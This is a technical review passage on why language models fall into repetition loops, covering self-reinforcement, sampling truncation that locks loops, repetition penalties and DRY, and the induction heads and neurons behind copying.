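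The table compares 100-token continuations under greedy decoding. Unlikelihood training is an alternative method that lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred. MAUVE is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated texts resemble human-written ones.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity on human text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
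| Unlikelihood | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

DITTO reversed the feedback. When Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence to the trained model, its probability fell with each copy. The model also became slightly better at predicting human text. In a comparison of greedy continuations, human raters preferred DITTO to standard training 84% of the time. (Under top-p sampling there was little to correct. Repeated four-word sequences fell from 1.4% to about 1%, and human text has 1.1%.)

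More than a fifth of the four-word sequences in texts generated greedily with DITTO were still repeats. One text quotes a critic as writing, "Fast Eddie is a fine actor, and he is a fine actor", and then moves on to the Academy Awards. Feedback from whole sentences therefore accounts for only part of the repetition under greedy decoding.

Unlikelihood training produced far fewer repeats than DITTO, but when Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence by hand, its probability still rose with each copy. A model can apparently avoid loops most of the time and still have the tendency that sustains them.

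When Xu and colleagues limited the repeated passages in the training examples to 150 tokens, the model avoided repetition at first, but the probability of repetition gradually rose again in longer sequences. They left the question of why copies raise this probability for later work.

### Words that recur without a loop

Repeating just two tokens can produce the feedback, even when the text around them changes. Yan and colleagues took strings of tokens, kept two tokens in place and replaced all the others with new random ones in every copy. After several copies, the first of the two made the second much more probable. The second token's probability rose from about zero to 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if other tokens separated them, with little difference between short and long gaps. The effect was stronger in larger models. It also helps a model follow the format of examples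 in a prompt.

Yan and colleagues think that models learn this from ordinary text. In Wikipedia passages, the more often a word had occurred, the more likely it was to come next. This pattern alone is weak evidence, because a word that has occurred 50 times in a passage is probably "the", which would be likely to come next even if the words were in random order.

Their other test is more convincing. They trained small models to continue passages with some tokens missing. Removing the tokens that would recur in the continuation hurt prediction more than removing the same number of random tokens. Earlier occurrences of a word therefore help predict later ones, and training rewards a model for using them. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, also trace self-reinforcement to repetitions in the training data.

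The feedback from repeating a single word could grow into a loop. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, studied models that listen and speak at the same time. In one model, PersonaPlex, the word that dominated a repetitive stretch had already become more frequent before the stretch began. But the researchers chose each word because it later dominated, which makes an early rise less surprising.

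To test the effect directly, Kim and colleagues inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into a model's recent output. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model used it in the next 20 seconds, both in PersonaPlex and in a second model, Moshi. This shows that recent use of a word leads to more use, but it doesn't show that every loop starts this way.

The feedback weakens when a new sentence begins. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gave language models up to 30 copies of a single word. The probability that the same word would come next rose with the number of copies and leveled off at around 20. In a new sentence after the copies, the word's probability rose at first but then fell as Wang added more copies. In the largest model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, this probability dropped from 22% after three copies to 6.5% after 30.

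The average curve turned down before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. (Wang puts more weight on how far each word falls from its own peak, a figure that is positive in all 13 models. But it can never be negative, so the average curves are better evidence.)

Even after the fall, the word was much more probable than without the copies. In the four models that Wang examined more closely, its probability was at least 4% after 30 copies and less than 0.1% with none. A model that leaves a loop may therefore keep overusing the loop's words for a while.

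### Why a text that is poor in words may stay poor

Another possible feedback involves no particular word or phrase. Mazzolini and colleagues consider a growth rule in which the chance that the next word is new depends on how varied the text has been so far:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\frac{h}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of running words so far, $h$ is the number of types among them, and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1, about 0.54 for Project Gutenberg books. At that value, a book with 2,000 types after 10,000 words would add about 11 new types in the next hundred words, and one with 1,500 types would add about 8.

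Treating this chance as the slope of the curve gives the equation $dh/dm = \alpha h/m$. If a text has $h_0$ types after $m_0$ words, the solution is

$$h(m) = h_0\left(\frac{m}{m_0}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Every text's vocabulary grows by the same factor, so proportional differences never disappear. If two texts have 400 and 300 types after 1,000 words, they have 1,387 and 1,040 after 10,000, and the second still has 25% fewer. If the chance of a new word depended only on length, both texts would gain 987 types, and the shortfall would shrink to 7%.

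Gutenberg books and Wikipedia articles fit the rule well. At any given length, the number of new types in the next hundred words rises in proportion to the number of types so far. The rule also explains why long books differ in vocabulary as much as short ones do, relative to the average. A text that has more types early on keeps adding new ones faster, so the relative differences persist. If the chance of a new word didn't depend on the existing vocabulary, lucky and unlucky stretches would largely cancel out over a long text.

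Mazzolini and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They made prompts by drawing words at random according to their frequency in English books. The prompts had no topic or style, and those of the same length differed in their number of types only by chance. The researchers cut the models' continuations to between 200 and 400 words. On average, the number of types in a continuation increased linearly with the number in its prompt.

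Since the prompts were random, something about a more varied prompt must make the continuation more varied. But the experiment does not show that the models follow the growth rule, which concerns words that are new to the whole text. Mazzolini and colleagues counted all the distinct words in the continuation, including any that were already in the prompt, so a model that only copied words from its prompt would also score higher after a more varied prompt.

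They also warn that hidden differences between texts can produce the same pattern without any feedback. Suppose each author draws words at random from a bag, and some authors have larger bags. Those authors use more types in the first 1,000 words and also add more in the next hundred. Their early variety does not cause the later variety, because both result from the size of the bag. More generally, if each text follows Heaps' law with its own constant $K$, the slope of its curve is $\beta V/n$, which is the growth rule in different symbols.

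In books, the hidden difference could be the topic, since some topics need a wider vocabulary. Mazzolini and colleagues suggest that even a random prompt may steer a model toward one of several kinds of text it learned in training, each with its own variety of words. One could test whether feedback also plays a role by taking a half-finished text, replacing some of its rarer words with synonyms already in the text, and letting the model continue. If the topic stayed the same but the model added fewer new words than it did after the original text, feedback would be the better explanation.

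A verbatim loop flattens the vocabulary growth curve for as long as it lasts. Under the growth rule, the chance of a new word never reaches zero. The curve of a text that starts with few distinct words therefore keeps rising, but it stays a constant percentage below the curve of a text that starts with more.

The growth rule therefore cannot explain the fall-off of 2021 by itself, because the transformers' average curve followed the human one at first. Something else, such as a temporary loop, would have to slow the supply of new words partway through, and the rule would then make the loss permanent. Suppose a text has 400 types after 1,000 words, loops for the next 1,000 words, and then returns to the rule, with $\alpha$ at 0.54. It has 31% fewer types than a text that never looped, both at 2,000 words and at 10,000. If it instead gained as many new types after the loop as the other text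 did over the same stretch, the shortfall would shrink to 13% by 10,000 words.

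## Why a loop does not end once it has begun

After several copies of a sentence, a model gives each token of the next copy a probability close to one. Pure sampling still leaves a small chance of a different token, so the loop eventually ends. Common sampling rules can reduce this chance to zero. To work out when this happens, Chen and Wang started with a span that had already repeated several times and calculated how long it would continue.

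### The chance of another copy

As long as a text stays in a loop, its next tokens are known in advance. A researcher can therefore feed the repeated text to the model and read off the probability of each loop token without waiting for the model to fall into a loop. If the loop has $L$ tokens and the text already contains $k$ copies, the chance of at least $m$ more is

$$P(m \text{ more copies}) = Q_k\,Q_{k+1}\cdots Q_{k+m-1}, \qquad Q_j = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_{j,l}.$$

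Here $q_{j,l}$ is the probability that the sampling rule picks the loop's $l$-th token when $j$ complete copies precede it, and $Q_j$ is the probability of completing one more copy. The formula is exact for any sampling rule. In a check with random draws, the predicted survival rate was 0.786 and the observed rate was 0.789.

If each token in a ten-token loop has a probability of 0.99, pure sampling completes another copy with a probability of $0.99^{10}$, or 0.904. The expected number of further copies is $0.904/(1-0.904)$, or about nine, and the chance of at least 50 more is below 1%.

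Under top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$, the same loop never ends. At each step, the model gives the loop token a probability of 99%. That exceeds the threshold on its own, so top-p drops every other token and the loop token's probability becomes 1. Chen and Wang call such a position locked.

A loop can still end if even one of its tokens is less certain, but truncation makes it last longer. Suppose one of the ten tokens has a probability of 0.85 and its strongest rival has 0.10. Top-p now keeps both at that position and picks the loop token 89% of the time. The loop lasts for 8.5 more copies on average, compared with 3.5 under pure sampling.

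### When a position locks

For top-p with a threshold above one half, a position locks, meaning that only the loop token can be chosen, exactly when that token's probability reaches the threshold. Min-p, another form of truncation, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one. With a fraction of 0.1, a position locks when the loop token is more than ten times as likely as any other token. Under greedy decoding, a position locks sooner than under either method, as soon as the loop token is more likely than any other.

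Lowering the temperature makes positions lock more easily if the program applies temperature before top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, a position is certain to lock under top-p 0.9 if the loop token has a probability of 0.823, and at 0.5 a probability of 0.75 is enough. If the program applies top-p first, temperature has no effect on which positions lock.

To see how often models reach these thresholds, Chen and Wang gave eleven instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, up to 200 copies of each passage. The passages were sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia articles and short hand-written texts such as dialogue lines and code. They counted a passage as locked if every position stayed locked through the last ten copies. Depending on the model, between 71% and 100% of the 150 sampled passages were locked under top-p 0.9, while none were locked under pure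 sampling.

A loop takes time to lock because every position has to reach the threshold. Until then, the text can still leave the loop at its least certain token. Half of the sentences had locked after 5 copies in the fastest model and after 71 in the slowest.

With pure sampling, a model can always leave a loop, but for some models the chance is very small. After 200 copies of the repeated text, the median chance of leaving during the next copy was about one in ten for Llama-3.2-3B and one in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. A limit of a few thousand tokens would nearly always cut off the Qwen text before the loop ended.

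This also happened when the models wrote freely. With their default settings, 59 of 360 texts by Qwen3-4B and 54 of 360 by Llama-3.1-8B looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit. Without truncation, but still at a temperature of 0.6, no loop could lock, yet 53 Qwen texts and 40 Llama texts still looped to the limit. At a temperature of 1, the numbers fell to 24 for Qwen and zero for Llama.

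A low temperature alone can therefore produce loops that last as long as anyone lets the model run. Consider again a loop token with a probability of 0.99, and suppose it has a single rival. A temperature of 0.6 raises its probability to about 0.9995. The chance of staying in the loop for 3,000 tokens is then 24%, whereas at a temperature of 1 it is practically zero. (The higher temperature may also have prevented some loops from starting, so the free-running tests do not isolate its effect on loops already under way.)

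However, pure sampling reduced the share of Llama's answers that contained at least 90% of the number of items requested, from 53% with the default settings to 23%.

### Entering a loop and staying in it

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. They estimate the probability of a repetitive text as at most

$$R\,\rho^{\,\ell},$$

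where $R$ is the chance of entering a loop at all, $\rho$ is the highest chance of remaining in it for one more step, and $\ell$ is the number of steps in a row that make the text count as repetitive. Halving $R$ halves the result. Lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts it by a factor of eight if $\ell$ is 50, because the change applies at every step. (The formula treats each text as having one chance to get stuck, although a text can leave a loop and enter it again.)

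Under top-p, $\rho$ depends only on the tokens that truncation keeps, so giving more probability to discarded tokens does not make the loop easier to leave. A lock occurs when truncation removes every alternative, which makes $\rho$ equal to 1.

Lee and colleagues also tested how easily a text can avoid a loop just as it begins. They generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found where each repetitive text first began to repeat a sequence. They replaced two tokens there with alternatives from the model's two most likely candidates and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding.

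The greedy result is better evidence because greedy decoding would have produced the same loop again without the replacement, while a second random draw might have avoided it. About two-fifths of the greedy texts still ended up repetitive after the replacement. The method also doesn't help while a model is generating text, because a program can identify the start of a loop only after the repetition has appeared.

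Lee and colleagues mainly study pruning, which removes parts of a network to reduce the computation it needs. Removing attention heads and other internal units raised the share of repetitive texts from 5.9% to 12.4% under top-p, and removing whole layers raised it to 15.4%. Under greedy decoding, both kinds of pruning raised it from 27% to about 63%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a pruned model no longer gives similar probabilities to several plausible next tokens, so one continuation dominates and the alternatives fall outside the set that top-p keeps.

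They developed two training methods to restore those alternatives. Together, the methods cut the share of repetitive texts from a pruned Llama-3.1-8B from 7.3% to 0.6%, but raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.1. They also tested the model by repeating a sentence ten times, and its probability of continuing the repetition rose more slowly after the new training. This shows weaker self-reinforcement, but not how many loops the model still could not leave under top-p, because the test counted every other token as a possible exit, including those that top-p would drop.

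### Penalties with and without a limit

If loops persist because the loop token is too probable, subtracting enough from its score should end them. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already occurred, while a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each time the token has occurred. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Advanced usage* presents both as ways to reduce repetitive sequences.

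Subtracting $d$ from a logit divides the token's odds by $e^d$. A position therefore stays locked under top-p whenever

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - d \;\ge\; \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $q$ is the loop token's original probability. With $p = 0.9$ and no penalty, the position locks at a probability of 0.9. A penalty of 1 raises that to 0.961, a penalty of 2 to 0.985 and a penalty of 3 to 0.9945. Self-reinforcement can carry a token past all of these. After 200 copies, the typical loop token had a probability of about 0.9975 in the model with the weakest reinforcement, and much closer to 1 in the others.

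A penalty that grows with every copy eventually overtakes any fixed advantage the loop token has. Suppose the log of the ratio of the loop token's probability to the combined probability of all unused tokens is 10. The lock holds only while this log ratio is at least 2.2, so a frequency penalty of 0.5 per occurrence breaks it after at most 16 copies. But llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens by default. In a loop of 20 tokens, a token that occurs once per copy is counted at most four times, so the penalty stops growing at 2.

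The table shows the share of passages that stayed locked in Chen and Wang's test, from the lowest to the highest of the eleven models.

| Sampling rule | Passages still locked |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 85–100% |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | 89–100% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 71–100% |
| Top-p 0.9, presence penalty of 1 | 19–100% |
| Top-p 0.9, frequency penalty of 0.5 over the last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
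| Top-p 0.9, repetition penalty of 1.1 over the last 64 tokens | 7–99% |
| Top-p 0.9, frequency penalty over the whole text | 0 |

All three low figures among the limited penalties come from Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the passages locked in a loop. A frequency penalty over the whole text left none locked, as the theory predicts.

The same reasoning may explain why a presence penalty of 1.2 only partly worked in Wang and colleagues' financial-code system, which used greedy decoding. The penalty stopped the model from repeating business rules, but not from repeating a method name or the closing statement of a diagram. A penalty of this size prevents a token from being repeated only if an unused token is at least 30% as likely. Beam search ended all three kinds of repetition, but only if it stopped as soon as it had enough finished candidates.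 Otherwise, 60% of runs still repeated.

A growing penalty can break a loop only if unused tokens still have some probability, because it also weakens the alternatives already used. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model with 27 billion parameters that reads and writes single bytes, of which there are only 256. Every common byte has occurred within a few steps, so the penalties lower nearly all the logits together. Lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, and neither the presence nor the frequency penalty had any effect on the model's loops.

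Penalizing repetition across the whole text also affects ordinary words, which have to recur. Even a frequency penalty of 0.1 reduced the number of Llama-3.1-8B's texts that looped to the limit from 54 to 7, but the model produced only 43% of the items requested instead of 66%. The penalty made loops end but did not prevent them from starting, since 85 texts contained a loop at some point, compared with 58 without it. It would also distort a vocabulary growth curve, because it makes every used word less likely whether or not the text is looping.

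Unlike the other two penalties in the table, the repetition penalty divides a used token's logit by a constant if the logit is positive and multiplies it by that constant if it is negative. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that the result depends on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose a used token has a logit of 10 and an unused one has 8. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the first to 7.7, so the unused token wins. Subtracting 9 from every logit before the penalty would leave the model's probabilities unchanged, but the two logits would then be 1 and −1, and the penalty would lower the used token's logit only to 0.77, so it would still win.

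Hollows added 5 to every logit of five models in one run and subtracted 5 in another. Without a repetition penalty, greedy decoding produced the same text both times. With a penalty of 1.3, 58% to 96% of the tokens differed, although many of those differences followed from the first one in each text. The same penalty setting therefore has a different strength in each model.

The penalty can also ruin text that has to repeat certain symbols. JSON, a common data format, needs the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout. On 200 JSON tasks, a penalty of 1.3 cut the share of valid outputs from 97% to 23%. Applying the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities instead restored the 97%, but made the penalty weaker. The logarithm of a probability of 0.999 is close to zero, so multiplying it by 1.3 changes almost nothing, and this version has little effect on the near-certain tokens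 in a loop.

### How DRY works, and where it stops

A more selective penalty applies to repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed one, DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), in 2024, and several programs for running models on personal computers have adopted it. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) describe and test it in *Don't Repeat Yourself*.

At each step, DRY compares the end of the text with everything before it. If the last $n$ tokens have occurred earlier in the same order, DRY lowers the logit of the token that followed them then. With the default settings, the penalty is

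$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,n-2}$$

for matches of at least two tokens. It is 1.4 for a match of three tokens, 4.3 for five and 70 for ten. A loop without interruptions soon produces a match long enough to overcome any preference for the next token.

Weidmann and colleagues measured how often a token extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens. Across 16,566 texts from three models, DRY cut this rate by 47%, from 12.4% of steps to 6.5%. Penalizing random tokens just as often lowered it only to 12.1%, so DRY's reduction came from targeting tokens that would extend a repeat. But the main test used pure sampling and texts of at most 256 tokens. No position could lock under those conditions, so the test did not show whether DRY breaks locked loops.

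DRY never penalizes line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, and it does not extend a match across them. These symbols are called sequence breakers, and without them DRY would penalize the labels and punctuation that a table or dialogue has to repeat. On formatting tasks, removing the breakers raised the share of steps with a wrongly penalized symbol from 1.2% to 28.4%.

Chen and Wang noticed that breakers also limit the penalty. If the longest stretch between two breakers in a loop has $g$ tokens, no match can be longer than $g - 1$, however many copies the text contains. The penalty is then at most 0.8 for a stretch of three tokens, 4.3 for six and 13.1 for eight. A JSON record such as a name in quotation marks, a colon and a value may have only one or two tokens between breakers, in which case DRY doesn't penalize it.

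They tested this by inserting a colon at regular intervals into passages of 24 tokens and repeating them. Of the passages locked under top-p alone, DRY left all 387 locked when a colon followed every two tokens, 61% when one followed every six, and only 1 of 415 when one followed every eight. When they used semicolons, which are not breakers, in otherwise identical passages, DRY unlocked all 2,843, so the breakers were responsible.

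Loops in freely written text followed the same pattern. In 1,780 texts from three models, the default settings produced 233 loops, of which 110 had at most seven tokens between breakers. With DRY there were 109 loops, and every one of them was of this kind. DRY had removed all the loops with longer stretches and, in total, hardly any of the others. (Loops with at most five tokens between breakers became more common, rising from 70 to 83, probably because some texts that avoided one loop fell into another.)

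Removing the breakers also removed the loops, but it cut the share of valid JSON by about half. Chen and Wang instead added a count term, a penalty based on how many times each token has followed the same 24 tokens earlier in the text, breakers included. The penalty starts at 0.8 after two occurrences and triples with each further one, reaching 21.6 after five and 64.8 after six. The largest margin they measured for any loop was 37.6, so six occurrences are enough for the penalty to exceed it.

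The comparison of settings used 1,800 texts that five models wrote in response to prompts for structured output such as JSON, tables and lists.

| Setting | Texts with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY with the count term | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

Most loops that began under the default settings or DRY continued to the limit. With DRY and the count term together, 34 loops still began, but all ended. These loops typically lasted five or six copies in the two models for which Chen and Wang report duration.

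### The price of suppressing repetition

DRY, a penalty on repeated sequences, also discourages useful repetition. Chen and Wang tested it with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH-500. DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. The largest loss was Qwen's on MATH-500, from 83.0% to 68.8%.

Solutions to mathematics problems often reuse expressions, and DRY begins to penalize this reuse after a match of only a few tokens. In one solution with DRY, Qwen correctly derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ but gave $(a+5)(a+2)$ as its final answer. Qwen solved 85 MATH-500 problems without DRY that it failed with DRY, and in 58 of those failures it ran out of tokens. The count term alone kept accuracy within one point of the default on both benchmarks, because it applies only after a match of 24 tokens with at least two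 earlier occurrences.

Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss. In their tests, Llama-3-70B solved 92.1% of GSM8K problems without DRY and 92.0% with it. Their model was much larger than Qwen, and their version of DRY checked only the last 1,024 tokens for repetition. Using that shorter range reduced Qwen's loss on MATH-500 from 14.2 points to 9.2, so the range explains only part of the disagreement. Nobody has tested Llama-3-70B with DRY on the harder MATH-500 problems.

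DRY also interferes when a user asks for repetition. On tasks such as copying a sentence several times or writing a song with a chorus, DRY reduced the share of correct outputs from over 90% to about 10%. Some copies contained extra spaces, which made them different enough to avoid the penalty. A sampling rule can detect that a sequence has occurred before, but not whether the user wanted it again.

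### What the exit cannot explain

The rate of loops depends strongly on the type of text. With the default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its responses to structured prompts but in none of its 180 prose texts. Llama-3.1-8B looped about twice as often on structured prompts as on prose. Three further models looped in 1% to 34% of their structured outputs. (A few prompts can affect these rates considerably. Three structured prompts accounted for 62 of the 109 loops that remained under DRY.)

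Locks do not explain this difference. Most of the passages in the eleven-model test were ordinary Wikipedia sentences, and all 150 sampled passages locked in Qwen3-4B under top-p 0.9. After only three copies, the model had an average chance of 37% of continuing the loop to the end of the measurement, up to 200 copies. If Qwen's prose had often reached three copies, some of those 180 texts would probably have looped. Prose seems to stay free of loops mainly because they don't start, and the survival formula applies only after a loop has started.

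The formula also does not cover texts that repeat themselves inexactly. When Chen and Wang added the count term to DRY, the share of texts that had no verbatim loop but in which more than half the lines nearly duplicated an earlier line rose from 8.9% to 12.2% for Qwen3-4B, and from 17.8% to 19.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some loops had turned into a series of slightly different lines, so a text can leave a loop and still add little that is new. Even so, texts with either kind of repetition became less common overall.

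A text can have fewer distinct words than human writing without ever entering a loop, and calculations about leaving loops do not apply to such a text. Neither Chen and Wang nor Weidmann and colleagues plotted distinct words against text length, so we do not know how much of the fall-off in vocabulary growth would remain if every loop ended after a few copies.

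## The parts of a transformer that copy earlier text

Each copy of a sentence makes another copy more probable. Researchers who have looked inside the network for the cause mainly suspect attention heads that find an earlier passage and copy what followed it.

### How an induction head works

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The units of the feed-forward network are called neurons.

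At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query $q_t$ of the current position with the key $k_i$ of each position up to that point, and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad s_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The head then adds up the values, each weighted by its share, and passes the result on.

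An induction head is an attention head that completes the pattern "A B ... A" with "B". Catherine Olsson and colleagues described such heads in detail in 2022. An example is the text "Ruth Okafor sold the boat because Ruth", with each word as one token. In an early layer, a different head attends from each position to the one before it, so the vector for "Okafor" now records that the previous token was "Ruth". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ruth" has a query that matches any position with "Ruth" before it, which here is only "Okafor". If "Okafor" has a score of 6 and the other six positions score 0, it receives 98.5% of the attention.

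The head then raises the logit of the token it has found. An increase of 5 would raise the probability of "Okafor" from 0.1% to 13%. None of this requires information about Ruth Okafor, and the head would complete a pair of random tokens just as well.

Copying through attention could explain why repetition reinforces itself. In a longer text, a matching position shares attention with many others. If 1,000 other positions score 0 and each match scores 6, one match gets 29% of the attention, five get 67% between them and twenty get 89%. In a loop, the same token follows every match, so each copy strengthens the same prediction. These scores are invented, but the matches' share of attention rises steeply and then levels off, much as the measured probabilities do.

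### Why models need these heads

Models also rely on induction heads for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model has to continue the repeating format with new content.

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B ten examples of a made-up sorting task and then a new item. In one task, strings with a repeating pattern, such as XHXH, were labeled "Foo", and strings such as ZEWF were labeled "Bar". To test how much the model relied on these heads, they switched off the ones that, in repeated random sequences, attended most strongly to the earlier copy of the next token. Switching off one of the model's 1,024 heads made little difference, but switching off three or more cut the share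 of patterned strings that it labeled correctly by about 76%.

Part of this drop may come from the model answering "Bar" more often, since it got better at labeling strings that had no pattern after three of its heads were removed. Performance on tasks with pairs of words dropped less, by 53% to 63%. Removing induction heads to reduce repetition would therefore also make the model much worse at these tasks.

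### When copying heads dominate the output

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a gentler remedy in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They theorize that a loop arises when induction heads outweigh all other heads, a condition they call toxicity.

They provoked the repetition on purpose by asking five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. When they requested more than eight copies, they supplied the first eight tokens of the answer. The models usually wrote too many copies, and the excess grew dramatically once the requested number passed a certain point. But the models often stopped too early when the token was rare.

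To find the responsible heads, Wang's team used activation patching, which transplants one part's output from one run of the model into another. In the clean run, the model reads random tokens that contain a pair "A B" and end in "A". In the corrupted run, another token replaces "B", so the model has nothing to copy. The researchers then repeat the corrupted run with one head's output from the clean run and measure how much of the logit for "B" returns:

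$$I = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the logit is 12 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 4 after the transplant, the head scores 0.2. Wang's team treated the top 2% of heads as induction heads and called a generation step toxic if these heads accounted for at least 65% of the total influence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the induction heads' share of the influence rose sharply while the model was repeating a token but stayed fairly low while it answered benchmark questions.

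This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems because the user had asked for copies, so copying heads should dominate whether or not the model stops at the right number. Comparing runs that stopped on time with runs that did not would be more informative. The theory also includes a proof that toxicity makes entropy collapse, but the proof assumes one token is already almost certain.

The remedy divides the output of the induction heads by $\log(t+2)$ at generation step $t$. With natural logarithms, this leaves 40% of their output at step 10, 22% at step 100 and 16% at step 512. When asked for 512 copies, the modified model wrote about 119 on average instead of running to the limit. Halving the heads' output at every step did not stop the runaway repetition. Perplexity rose only from 2.21 to 2.25.

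Wang and colleagues write that the modified model accurately follows requests for up to 512 copies, but 119 is less than a quarter of 512. The scaling seems to have stopped the excess copying by weakening copying in general, including copying the user wanted. Wang and colleagues also did not scale down randomly chosen heads for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to induction heads.

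Models asked to repeat a single word endlessly often stop and produce unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) link this to attention sinks, the unusually high attention that heads give to the first token of a text. Models need these sinks to produce fluent output. A long run of identical tokens can therefore disturb the model enough to end the repetition.

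### Neurons and features that respond to repetition

Neurons are involved as well as attention heads. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become more active once a text starts to repeat. They used three English models and one Japanese model, each with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. The models continued from ten randomly sampled tokens, without being asked to repeat anything. For each model, Hiraoka and Inui kept 1,000 texts in which the same ten-token sequence occurred three times at equal intervals.

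Researchers compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the second occurrence of the repeated sequence with its average over the 30 tokens from that point on. Only a few neurons showed a large increase. These "repetition neurons" became still more active as the repetition continued. Most were in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers.

Hiraoka and Inui then tested 100 new repetitive texts per model. Switching off the repetition neurons from the start of the second copy reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. This worked better than switching off random neurons. They conclude that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem, and they don't explain the other 70%.

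Forcing the neurons on in texts without repetition made more of those texts repetitive. In a text about stainless steel sinks, Gemma-2B finished its sentence normally and then began to repeat sentences from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to promote copying earlier text, not just repeating the latest word. But forcing random neurons on also made many texts repetitive, though fewer, which suggests that almost any disturbance to the network can cause loops.

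Doan and colleagues found that the effect of switching off repetition neurons depends on their layer. Doing so in the last fifth of the layers cut the correct labeling of patterned strings by up to 60%, but in the middle layers it reduced repetition with only a small loss on the labeling tasks. If this holds for other models, neurons are a more precise target for reducing repetition than attention heads, because removing just three heads can disable in-context learning.

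A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Their paper, *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, covers GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To choose which layers to search, they used artificial prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how strongly each layer pushed the model toward another "Jack" rather than "Jackson". They then turned up the features in those layers one by one while the model answered questions, and called a feature a repetition feature if the answers scored at least 0.4 on a measure of word repetition.

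The table gives the average scores for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change to the model | List questions | Simple factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| All repetition features turned up | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| As many ordinary features turned up | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| All repetition features switched off | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The second row was almost certain to be high because the researchers had selected the features for this effect. Switching the features off better tests whether the model uses them. Doing so lowered the score for list questions, which often lead to repetition, but hardly changed the score for simple questions, where there was little repetition to remove.

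### The same loop from two different prompts

All these studies look for the parts of the model behind repetition in general, while Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether the same loop can have different causes. They prompted Pythia base models with the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, the 1.4-billion-parameter model started repeating itself after 82% of these openings.

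The researchers made two prompts from each repetitive text. The natural prompt contained the human-written opening and the text the model wrote before the loop began. The induced prompt contained only two copies of the looping sequence. Both prompts led to the same loop, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop began rather than from the repeated words.

The first difference was in the model's confidence. After natural prompts, the model predicted the loop's tokens with high probability and low entropy from the first cycle. In the induced condition, probability started much lower and rose steeply once the text contained two copies. The conditions became similar in later cycles.

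Part of this gap comes from how the two conditions are set up. The natural prompt includes the context that led greedy decoding to write the sequence, so each token was already the model's first choice. In the induced condition, measurements start with a single copy of the sequence, often a fragment that begins mid-sentence, with no earlier context to make its words likely.

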